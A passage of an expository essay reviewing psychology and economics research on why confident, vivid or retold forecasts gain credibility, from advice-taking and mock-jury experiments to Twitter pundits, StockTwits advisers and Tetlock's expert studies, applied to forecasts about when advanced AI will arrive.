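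People's opinions of an adviser didn't always match their use of the advice. When participants could buy feedback, they rated confident and unsure advisers about equally but followed the confident ones more. Surveys of whether people trust confident forecasters could therefore miss some of the forecasters' influence.

Price and Stone's students also had feedback, and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the students apparently had no money at stake and that a 15-point exaggeration may have been too small to notice. Feedback probably protects listeners much better from gross overconfidence than from mild overconfidence. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million tries, so listeners can tell that something is wrong without knowing statistics. An adviser who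 says 90% and is right 75% of the time can look excellent for quite a while.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Research on mock juries had already shown that confidence can make a witness less credible after a mistake. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes for the British Psychological Society in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible until the transcript included a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room, after which they found the unsure witness more credible. In the other, 103 people heard from two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident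 witness at first, but switched when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

The first experiment had only about a dozen students for each version of the transcript, so it is weak evidence by itself, but later work supports its finding. In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people presume confidence is justified until they learn how well it matches accuracy, and then judge the speaker by the match. People seem to acquire this skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) found that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers, while children of five and six did not, even though the children paid attention to confidence and accuracy separately.

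Vullioud, Clément and colleagues explain the penalty differently in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017). They argue that speaking confidently is like offering a guarantee, and that listeners accept the message because the speaker stands to lose by being wrong. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. An adviser whom participants had followed for sounding confident also lost more trust after the same failure than one they had followed for being competent.

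If that is also true of technology forecasts, a company head or eminent scientist whose forecast fails should lose less trust than an unknown person who attracted listeners only by sounding sure. That would fit Hanson's view that futurists' status matters more than their predictions.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), however, found no penalty. People who acted confident kept their standing in a group even after the others saw how poorly they had performed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suggested this might be because these people had shown confidence through voice and posture instead of stating it.

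In one experiment, 444 online participants chose a partner for a paid task, guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Both candidates had already done a practice round. Some participants read a statement from each candidate, one claiming to have beaten the vast majority of people and the other expecting a below-average score. The rest watched short videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round. One candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the other looked down and spoke softly.

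At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. Then everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among readers but only to 67% among viewers. A version with 201 new participants and a different task gave almost the same results.

The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. The man in the video had never claimed to be good at the task, so his score didn't contradict anything he had said. In a later experiment, they made it clear that the candidate's confident body language referred to his performance, and then his confidence did hurt him. A speaker who appears certain about AI on a stage or in a podcast, but gives no date or probability, has the same protection.

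### An unsure adviser and an uncertain forecast

Careful forecasters may be able to admit uncertainty without losing their audience, even before the outcome is known. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that listeners' reactions depend on what the uncertainty seems to be about. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants in total, people received advice and then predicted an uncertain event, such as the result of a sporting event. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

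Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure but". They did not mark advisers down for giving a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they picked advisers who gave uncertain advice more often than those who gave certain advice. However, people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", according to *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary by the business school Chicago Booth.

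"I'm not sure, but AGI might come by 2035" and "there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2035" may express the same belief. The first wording raises doubts about the speaker, while the second places the uncertainty in the future, so the speaker can still sound entirely competent. Forecasters who give percentages therefore need not lose credibility as Price and Stone's moderate adviser did, although participants in these studies weren't judging claims about AI.

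INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that Gaertig and Simmons's participants preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones close to 50%. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who most often give a median date, which is a 50% forecast. They could give another point on the same distribution. Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 27% chance that AI will match top experts by the end of 2028, so he could say there is a 73% chance that it won't. Listeners might prefer that to "50% by 2030", but it would make him sound like a sceptic even though his dates are early.

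Advisers seem to be at least as persuasive when they add a range to a single figure. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested numerical forecasts with and without a confidence interval, a range that the adviser expects to contain the answer with a stated probability. In all but one of their studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to use the adviser's forecast in place of their own when it came with an interval. This can be reconciled with Yaniv and Foster's finding that people preferred a narrow, wrong range to a wide, correct one, because that wide range was almost useless as an answer, while a forecast with an interval still includes a best estimate.

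Studies of science communication show similar results. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a figure less when its uncertainty was described in words, but that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. In Howe and colleagues (2019), Americans trusted scientists more when predictions of sea-level rise included both a best and a worst case. This gain disappeared when the message added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

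An honest AI forecast is often more like the storm-surge message. Ord's forecast for transformative AI, for example, has no firm latest date. "Between 2027 and 2050" gives firm earliest and latest dates and would probably inspire more trust than the full distribution, even though it omits the uncertainty readers most need to hear about.

The kind of uncertainty that listeners perceive may also matter. "I am 60% sure" sounds like a statement about the speaker's knowledge, while "there is a 60% chance" sounds like a statement about the world. In a talk, Rude (2023) proposed that such differences might explain why overprecise predictions increase experts' credibility in some experiments, while giving ranges does not reduce it in others.

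Listeners also differ. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation justified high certainty. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding about people who enjoy thinking, though enjoying thought and stopping to reflect aren't quite the same trait. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied. Advisers could even benefit from being less confident on average if their confidence varied more. Marcus's practice of sorting his annual AI predictions by how sure he is of them should therefore help him with such readers.

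### Whether confidence deserves trust

Following confident advisers can be reasonable even when some of them are bluffing. Bluffing works because most listeners have good reason to trust confident advice. Suppose that two thirds of the advisers who say "90%" are honest and right 90% of the time, while the other third are bluffing and right only 60% of the time. Confident advice will then be right 80% of the time. An unsure adviser who says "65%" and is right that often is less reliable. Listeners would do better with the unsure adviser only if bluffers made up more than five sixths of the confident ones.

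After one wrong call, the chance that a confident adviser is a bluffer rises from one in three to two in three, and the adviser's next call has a 70% chance of being right. After a second error, that chance falls to about 63%, and the listener should switch to the unsure adviser. The same reasoning would justify the mock jurors in turning against a confident witness after a mistake.

Studies disagree about how well confidence tracks accuracy in real life. Sah and colleagues cite some that found a correlation, though often a weak one, and others that found none. *Trust is a two way street*, a 2025 paper on persuasion, calls the relation "weak to nonexistent". Some of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of confidence as one.

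In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People who were confident in a particular judgment were more likely to be right about it, but people who were confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers repeated the study with 498 other people, they found the same result for particular judgments, but the result for general confidence was less consistent.

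A headline is already true or false when someone judges it, and that person may have relevant knowledge. This is less often the case for events decades away, so even confidence in a specific forecast may be a weaker guide there. Still, a forecaster who is 90% sure of one claim and 55% sure of another gives listeners a way to compare the two, while a generally self-assured manner may tell them nothing or mislead them. Yet the confident candidates in the 2019 videos displayed much the same manner, and it still appealed to viewers despite the candidates' poor scores.

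### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Most of the conflict between these experiments comes from whether listeners got quick, visible feedback. Listeners turned against overconfident advisers when they soon saw the error and could connect it to a definite statement the adviser had made. They followed the more confident advisers when they got no feedback or had to pay for it. Even with feedback, they did not notice mild exaggeration.

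People who hear a forecast about AI in the 2040s are in the same position as the participants who never learned the true weights, because they can't yet check whether it is right. Sah and colleagues make the same comparison for politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too long-term to assess.

In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback judge advisers by whether they agree with them, giving most weight to the opinions they themselves are surest of. Someone convinced that AI is overhyped would then come to trust confident sceptics, and someone convinced of the opposite would come to trust confident enthusiasts, even though no outcome had supported either view.

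A forecast of "AGI by 2027" can be checked at the end of 2027, barring disputes about definitions, while "AGI by 2060" can go unrefuted for decades. Confident people who name early dates therefore run a larger risk of embarrassment than equally confident people who name late ones. In the invented example of the bluffers, a listener gave up on a confident adviser only after seeing two errors, which would take forty years if the adviser made one twenty-year forecast at a time.

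## Experiments on vivid detail, memory and retelling

In the experiments on confident advisers, participants got the advice directly and used it within minutes. People usually encounter famous technology forecasts differently. They may hear a version someone else has shortened, or read a story about how the future could unfold and not think of it again for weeks. A forecast can change when someone shortens it, when people recall it later, and when they learn the outcome.

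### Adding detail to a forecast

Yaniv and Foster's listeners wanted informative answers, and one way to make a forecast more informative is to add events to it. This has a cost. For any two events *A* and *B*, the conjunction rule of probability holds that

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

because *A* happens every time that both happen. Adding an event to a forecast can therefore never make it more likely to come true, and usually makes it less likely. The losses build up quickly. A story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has a chance of 0.9¹⁰ of coming true in full, which is about 35%. The steps of a real scenario are seldom independent. If one underlying trend drives all ten, the chance could be as high as 90%, and if some steps make others harder, it could be well below 35%.

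Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Their best-known test describes Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

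In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran a test closer to technology forecasting than guessing a stranger's job. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group judged an outcome alone, and another judged the same outcome combined with a possible cause. A few months earlier, 245 students had answered similar questions. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that suits very small probabilities.

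| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

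The forecasters gave the whole story about Poland more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave to one part of it. People have little practice telling 0.1% from 0.5%, so the exact ratio probably means little, but the experts erred in the same direction as the students.

The causal link seems to matter more than the extra words. In another test, 58% of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age of a second, unrelated man instead, only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people first answer an easier question, how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened, and then adjust that answer too little.

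This helps some kinds of forecast more than others. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make outcomes seem more probable when they need a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. Scenarios do less for an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. In the ten-step story, each step has only a 10% chance of failing, but there is a 65% chance that at least one does. "Something will probably go wrong" is the better forecast, but anyone who turns it into a story has to pick one particular failure, and that story will be improbable.

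### Three defences of people who like scenarios

The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned something from the question. Someone who has never thought of a route to an outcome can reasonably raise their estimate of its probability after hearing of one. In that case, the other group's estimate was too low because they had not imagined the route. This defence works quite well for the flood, which few students would have connected with an earthquake. It works less well for Poland, which was under martial law in 1982, so most professional analysts had probably already considered a Soviet invasion. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

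Readers may also take a scenario such as *AI 2027* as an illustration of one path among many, much as a modal year is one point in a forecast distribution. For these readers, the relevant probability is that of the ending, which is at least as high as that of the whole story because other paths can lead to the same ending. Readers can therefore go wrong by letting a convincing story persuade them of all its details, or by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, getting 35%, and concluding that the ending is only 35% likely.

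The longest dispute has been about the wording of the questions. People who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might reasonably read the first as "bank teller and not a feminist". To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the simple option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the combination as more likely. In another version, which avoided the words "probability" and "and", students chose which of several color sequences to bet on in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. About 65% of those playing for real money picked GRGRRR over RGRRR, although the second sequence appears whenever the first one does.

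The objection largely doesn't apply to the test in Istanbul. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion". The post then asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offered a different criticism, that many such errors disappear when the questions ask for frequencies, such as how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had reported this effect themselves in 1983 and thought the format helped people notice the rule. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Jason Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's wider research program but not with his attempt to discredit the original findings. The frequency format is of limited help for technology forecasts. Whether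 AI matches human experts by 2030 is a single event, so there are no similar cases to count, although a forecaster can ask people to imagine 100 similar worlds.

### Whether vivid writing persuades

The details in these tests were mostly causes, stated in plain words. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and found little support for the more popular claim that people believe a message more if it is vivid, with striking images, anecdotes and emotional language. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote their verdict that the effect was "weak if existent at all". In 1988 Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues suggested why people believe in the effect anyway. Participants in their two experiments thought that vivid messages were more persuasive, even though vividness had not changed their own attitudes.

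Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. Without outliers, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. If attitudes are normally distributed, an effect of 0.31 means the typical reader of a vivid message is more favorable than about 62% of those who read a dull one. An effect of 0.17 means about 57%, and no effect would mean 50%.

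So vividness probably persuades, but only slightly. Even the lower figures may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. They thought it unlikely that journals' preference for positive results had distorted their findings, but small studies in their sample tended to show larger effects, and the statistical test for that distortion came close to significance.

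The effect also varied widely between experiments, and in some it reversed. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, presented messages on two social issues as if participants had come across them by accident. Under these conditions, people remembered the vivid messages less well and found them less persuasive, apparently because the colorful language and examples interfered with the argument. Someone half-listening to an interview about AI while cooking is probably in a similar position.

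Nearly all of the 43 experiments were about health or commercial products, and most participants were students, which makes them a poor match for technology forecasts. A person's attitude to a brand of soap or a cancer test also differs from a belief about when a technology will arrive. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't show whether vivid forecasts spread further. People might enjoy a dramatic forecast and repeat it to friends without finding it more believable than a dull one.

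### What people remember a day later

Vividness had larger effects in experiments where participants remembered more of the message, though only eight of the experiments on attitudes measured memory. The main advantage of stories could therefore be that people remember them better.

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) had 984 people form beliefs about three products from customer reviews. For one product, participants saw a statistic summarizing many reviews. For another, they read a story, which was a single review with details of the customer's experience. For the third, they got no extra information. They stated their beliefs immediately and again a day later, and they knew the information would affect their payment on the second day.

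At first, the statistics changed beliefs more than the stories did, which is sensible, since many reviews are better evidence than one. After a day, the average effect of a statistic had fallen by 73%, and that of a story by only 32%. At these rates, a statistic has to start out about two and a half times as influential as a story to remain more influential the next day.

In a debate about technology, the statistic might be the average time earlier inventions took to spread, and the story might be a scenario of how the next one will spread. The comparison is loose because a product review contains at least one real observation, whereas even a detailed scenario contains none from the future. One day is also much shorter than the time a forecast stays in circulation. Still, the result suggests that someone who reads a historical average and a scenario on the same afternoon will be influenced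 by the scenario for longer, even if the average seemed more convincing at the time.

Stories can keep some of their influence after people learn that they are wrong. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false numbers changed participants' beliefs little or not at all, while false stories had a substantial effect. A revised forecast isn't false in quite the same way. But if the finding carries over, when a forecaster publishes a scenario and then moves its dates back by three years, readers may update the dates but keep their general impression of the scenario.

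### What people leave out when they pass a forecast on

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025; first circulated in January 2024 as *Lost in Transmission*) is the most direct test of how a forecast loses its stated uncertainty. One of its examples is the "4% rule", a standard piece of advice about retirement savings. The rule began as a finding in a 1994 paper, whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later said he was surprised by how quickly people had dropped his caveats and turned the finding into a rule.

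In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two recorded opinions, each about a minute long, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer. Each recording argued that growth would go either up or down over the next year. The researchers varied both this direction, which they call the level of the forecast, and the forecast's reliability. In some recordings they changed only the wording, such as "definitely" to "possibly". In others, the reliable speaker was fluent and cited good sources and relevant credentials, while the unreliable one stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted having no expertise.

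Participants then recorded voice messages passing on what they had heard. One in ten could win $20, with better odds the more closely their message's effect on other people's beliefs matched the original's. Another 1,510 people listened to either originals or retellings, then estimated what the first speaker had predicted and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right.

Almost all the retold messages included the level, but only 30% to 45% included anything about reliability, depending on who coded them. Even messages as long as the originals usually left reliability out, so the participants weren't simply short of time.

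The listeners' beliefs give a more exact measure of the loss. Beliefs about the level differed by 1.37 standard deviations between the "up" and "down" forecasts among people who heard the originals, and by 0.88 among people who heard retold versions, a loss of 36%. Beliefs about reliability differed between the two kinds of speaker by 1.18 standard deviations in the originals and 0.12 after a single retelling, a loss of 90%.

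When asked, participants rated reliability about as important as the level, which suggests they thought it mattered for their bonus. They could also recall the reliability accurately several minutes later. The researchers then changed the instructions and the payment in several more experiments.

| What the people retelling the forecast had to do | Level lost | Reliability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change beliefs as the original did | 36% | 90% |
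| The same, with numbers in the forecast | 13% | 89% |
| Convey the content and meaning accurately | 32% | 73% |
| Convey both level and reliability accurately | 40% | 65% |
| The same, with a reminder on the recording screen | 53% | 39% |

Even when people's bonuses explicitly depended on conveying both the level and the reliability, they lost much more of the reliability than of the level. Only a reminder in large red letters closed the gap, but participants then conveyed the level less well. Conveying reliability wasn't especially hard either. When 97 people in another version could choose whether their payment would depend on level or reliability, 62% chose reliability.

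Graeber and his co-authors conclude that people mostly don't think about reliability while they are busy talking. One likely reason is that hardly anyone asks about it. In a large collection of recorded British conversations, the researchers used a language model to find 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand, such as a weather forecast. Only two explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Hedges such as "maybe" are also alike and fit any subject, so they are harder to recall than an argument about building permits, which is specific to one forecast.

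### Numbers, ranges and repeated retelling

Gaertig and Simmons found that advisers can give numerical probabilities without losing credibility, but these numbers are often lost when a forecast is retold. In the numerical version of the retelling experiment, the speaker predicted a change of, for example, 8%, and claimed to be either more than 90% or only 10% confident. About half of the retold messages mentioned reliability in some form, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure, compared with 45% that repeated the forecast figure. Retelling still removed 89% of the effect that the speaker's stated reliability had on listeners' beliefs. A forecast of "27% by the end of 2028" may therefore be credible to people who hear it directly, but others may hear only "2028".

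Retelling made unreliable forecasts more credible and reliable ones less credible by about the same amount, so forecasts did not sound more certain on average. Before retelling, a reliable forecast changed listeners' beliefs about house prices or revenue roughly twice as much as an unreliable one, and afterwards the two had about the same effect. This complicates the usual complaint that word of mouth favors confident forecasts, because a forecaster with good reasons for being certain loses influence relative to someone who is guessing, even if the guesser was honest about how weak the guess was.

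The task resembles real technology forecasting in that the recordings were forecasts based on actual news coverage, and the speakers gave arguments as well as conclusions. But the participants had to pass on whatever they heard, so the experiment can't show which forecasts people choose to repeat. The speakers and participants were also strangers to one another. When a forecast is attributed to a famous scientist or company head, listeners can use the name to judge its reliability, and people may repeat the name even when they leave out the hedges.

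Reliability in this experiment also means how far to trust the prediction, which isn't quite the same as how wide the forecast distribution is. A range such as "between 2027 and 2050" is part of the prediction itself. When retelling a forecast, people might repeat a range more often than they repeat "I'm not very sure", or they might shorten it to one of the two dates. The experiment did not include such ranges.

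Real forecasts often pass through several people. The experiment tested only one retelling, but if every retelling caused the same proportional losses, about a quarter of the original difference in level would remain after three retellings, and only a thousandth of the difference in reliability. Organisations seem to have a similar problem. Graeber and colleagues cite a review of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, which found that officials dropped several qualifiers when they turned the report into an executive summary, then treated its conclusions as more and more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

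*Lost Before Translation* (2026) studied much longer chains, in which AI language models retold a text to one another 100 times. Places, organisations and central figures survived best, while hedges, quotations and qualifying language disappeared quickly. Dates fell in between, at 35%. Telling the model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing. Few real forecasts go through 100 machine summaries, so the order in which details disappeared is more relevant than the amounts. If a forecast about AI lost details in the same order, the word "probably" would disappear first, then the year, then the company's name.

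### Remembering one's own predictions

Once the outcome is known, even the person who made a forecast can misremember it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), an early study of hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, they asked the students to recall those estimates as accurately as possible. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed hadn't.

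A modest error of this kind can make a forecaster look much better. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, it happened, and they now sincerely remember having said 50%. Their actual forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, but the one they remember would score 0.25, so they will think they did about twice as well as they did.

This task resembles technology forecasting more than the Linda and product-review tasks do, because the students gave probabilities for real, uncertain events. The main difference is that the students had to remember their forecasts for months at most, while someone who looks back on a forecast about the year 2000 may have made it in the 1970s. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested only people's memories of their own forecasts. Their result doesn't show that audiences credit well-known futurists with predictions they never made, although people who misremember their own estimates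 are unlikely to remember a stranger's perfectly.

A written forecast with a number and a deadline protects against hindsight bias, as long as somebody looks it up. A vague forecast protects much less, because its author and its audience can both reinterpret it to fit the outcome. A forecast that people know only from retelling also protects much less. If the version they heard didn't include a probability, they can't use it to check the probability they now remember.

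## Data on pundits, experts and their audiences

None of the advisers in these experiments became famous, but other researchers have studied forecasters with real audiences or reputations, including sports commentators, investment advisers on social media, political experts, psychologists and economists. Their studies give better evidence of whether fame is correlated with confidence or accuracy than of why.

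### Sports predictions on Twitter

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) asked whether audiences reward pundits more for being right or for sounding sure. The two economists had in mind Jim Cramer, a television stock-picker who told viewers that the investment bank Bear Stearns was fine a week before it collapsed. They studied sport instead, because a baseball game is over in an evening, while a stock forecast has no end date and a pundit can always say that people haven't waited long enough.

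Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, the researchers collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city, and used text-matching rules to find 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the verb's strength in a published ranking. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident, while "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. People who claimed sports expertise in their profiles counted as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, and otherwise as amateurs.

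Smith and Wooten then estimated how an account's follower count varied with its accuracy and confidence, controlling for its age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users. In *For pundits, it's better to be confident*, Shannon (2013) quotes the university's press release on the hit rates, which were slightly worse than a coin toss.

| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
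| Correct predictions | 47% | 45% |
| Extra followers for perfect accuracy | 3.5% | 7% |
| Extra followers for constant confidence | almost 17% | almost 20% |

A professional pundit with 100,000 followers would have nearly 17,000 more for sounding confident every time, but only 3,500 more for predicting every game correctly. A more realistic improvement of ten percentage points in accuracy would add well under 1% more followers.

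The timing makes these associations hard to treat as causal. The predictions cover one sporting season, but many of the accounts had been gaining followers for years, and a correct prediction can't have attracted people who were already following. Fame may also have made some forecasters more confident, or a lively personality may have led to both the followers and the strong verbs.

The verbs are also an imperfect measure of confidence. Smith and Wooten point out that they show how confident someone sounds, which may differ from how sure that person feels. "Destroy" also implies a bigger win than "beat", so the measure mixes confident forecasts with bold ones. And because "destroy" is more vivid, some followers may have found it more fun to read.

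The link between accuracy and followers is probably stronger than it appears in the data, because an account's measured accuracy depends partly on luck. The sports network ESPN made only 27 of the predictions, and the broadcaster Mike Greenberg made 13. If two accounts make 30 predictions each, one that is right 45% of the time will tie with or beat one that is right 55% of the time in about a quarter of cases. Luck probably affects the estimate for confidence less, because accounts are likely to differ more in style than in real skill at predicting baseball.

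Smith and Wooten conclude that the public, rather than television networks, creates the demand for confident pundits, because amateurs have no network to please and gain followers in much the same way. This is good evidence that audiences prefer confident pundits, though networks could still strengthen that preference through the people they hire. However, a 17% difference is small on a platform where some accounts have thousands of times as many followers as others. Most of a pundit's fame must come from something other than confidence, as Hanson would expect.

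A sidebar to the article describes PunditTracker, a website that graded 120 American pundits. The site's founders said that pundits advertise their hits far more than their misses, and that people soon forget predictions that something won't happen, even correct ones. This would make it hard for a sceptic to become famous for being right. PunditTracker used betting odds to give extra credit for unlikely predictions that came true, but such credit is fair only if misses also count.

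### Investment advice on StockTwits

Stock prices allow a more exact test of accuracy than a count of wins and losses. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studied 29,477 people who posted on StockTwits, a social network for investors, between July 2013 and January 2017. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. The researchers calculated the stock's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days, meaning its return beyond what the market and a few other standard factors would predict. A user's estimated skill is the average abnormal return after their positive and negative posts, with the sign reversed for negative ones.

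The average user's advice lost 0.63% a month by this measure, but individual results depended heavily on luck, with an average standard error of 3.88 percentage points. The results of 19.8% of users, some good and some bad, passed the usual test of statistical significance. About 5% would have passed by chance if nobody had any skill.

To separate skill from luck, the researchers treated each user's result as

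estimated skill = true skill + luck

where luck follows a normal distribution centered on zero, with a width given by that user's standard error. They assumed that true skill is positive for some people, exactly zero for others and negative for the rest. They then looked for the mixture of these groups that made the observed results most likely.

| Group | Share of users | Average monthly abnormal return |
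|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | 5.9% | +6.76% |
| Skilled | 21.6% | +1.42% |
| No skill | 16.0% | 0 |
| Antiskilled | 45.6% | −1.06% |
| Very antiskilled | 10.9% | −7.53% |

About 56% of users were "antiskilled", meaning that following their advice did worse than picking stocks at random. These users tended to recommend stocks that had recently risen, while skilled users tended to go against recent price movements and the general mood.

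This method is more informative about the crowd than about any one member. For a user whose advice gained 2% a month, with a fairly typical standard error of 2.6 points, the fitted model implies a 37% chance that the user is skilled and a 43% chance that the user is antiskilled but has been lucky. Followers who look only at past results would find it hard to tell the difference.

The researchers compared users' skill with their follower counts in February 2018, more than a year after the last posts in the data. Users' expected returns had no relation to their popularity. However, users who were one standard deviation more likely to be skilled had about 16% fewer followers. Those who were one standard deviation more likely to be antiskilled had about 8% more followers, and those who were one standard deviation more likely to have no skill had about 30% more. None of these measures explained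 more than 2% of the variation in follower counts.

Kakhbod and colleagues emphasise that antiskilled advisers are more popular than skilled ones. This is true, but the tendency is weak. Popularity is more strongly linked to having no skill. However, the model assigns the highest probability of no skill to people who have posted a great deal with average results, and people who post a great deal probably attract more followers. Skilled users posted less. The comparison with follower numbers doesn't adjust for how much people posted, so activity could explain much of the pattern.

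Small investors seemed to act on the bad advice. On the trading day after antiskilled users were positive about a stock, these investors bought more of it relative to what they sold. Posts by skilled users had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that people follow advisers whose investing habits resemble their own, even when those habits lose money.

The study doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether antiskilled users sounded more confident. Its results may be specific to StockTwits. The researchers contrast them with an estimate that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, a more selective investment site, could predict returns correctly. A 20-day test also can't fairly judge advice about the next five years.

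### Political experts in demand

The best-known evidence on fame and accuracy comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. He began to collect predictions that he could later check. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 82,361 predictions made by 284 experts over about twenty years, according to a summary on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap. The experts included professors and journalists with a wide range of political views.

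Most of the questions had three possible answers. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*, writes that the experts chose the right one less than a third of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. They were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Those forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as saying "50%" every time. If the experts had said "70%", they would have scored 0.21 with no extra knowledge of politics.

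Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made much difference to experts' accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Begley explains in *Why pundits get things wrong* that hedgehogs apply their big idea everywhere, dismiss opposing views and are extremely confident in their forecasts. Foxes combine many facts and doubt grand theories. They were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

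*Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review for *The New Yorker*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". CXO Advisory also reports a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence, but doesn't give its size. Even a statistically significant correlation could be small. In a sample of 284 people, a correlation of 0.12 would be significant but would explain little more than 1% of the differences in overconfidence between them.

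In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the result more strongly, as an inverse correlation between fame and accuracy. Overconfidence alone could produce this correlation, even if famous and obscure experts were equally knowledgeable.

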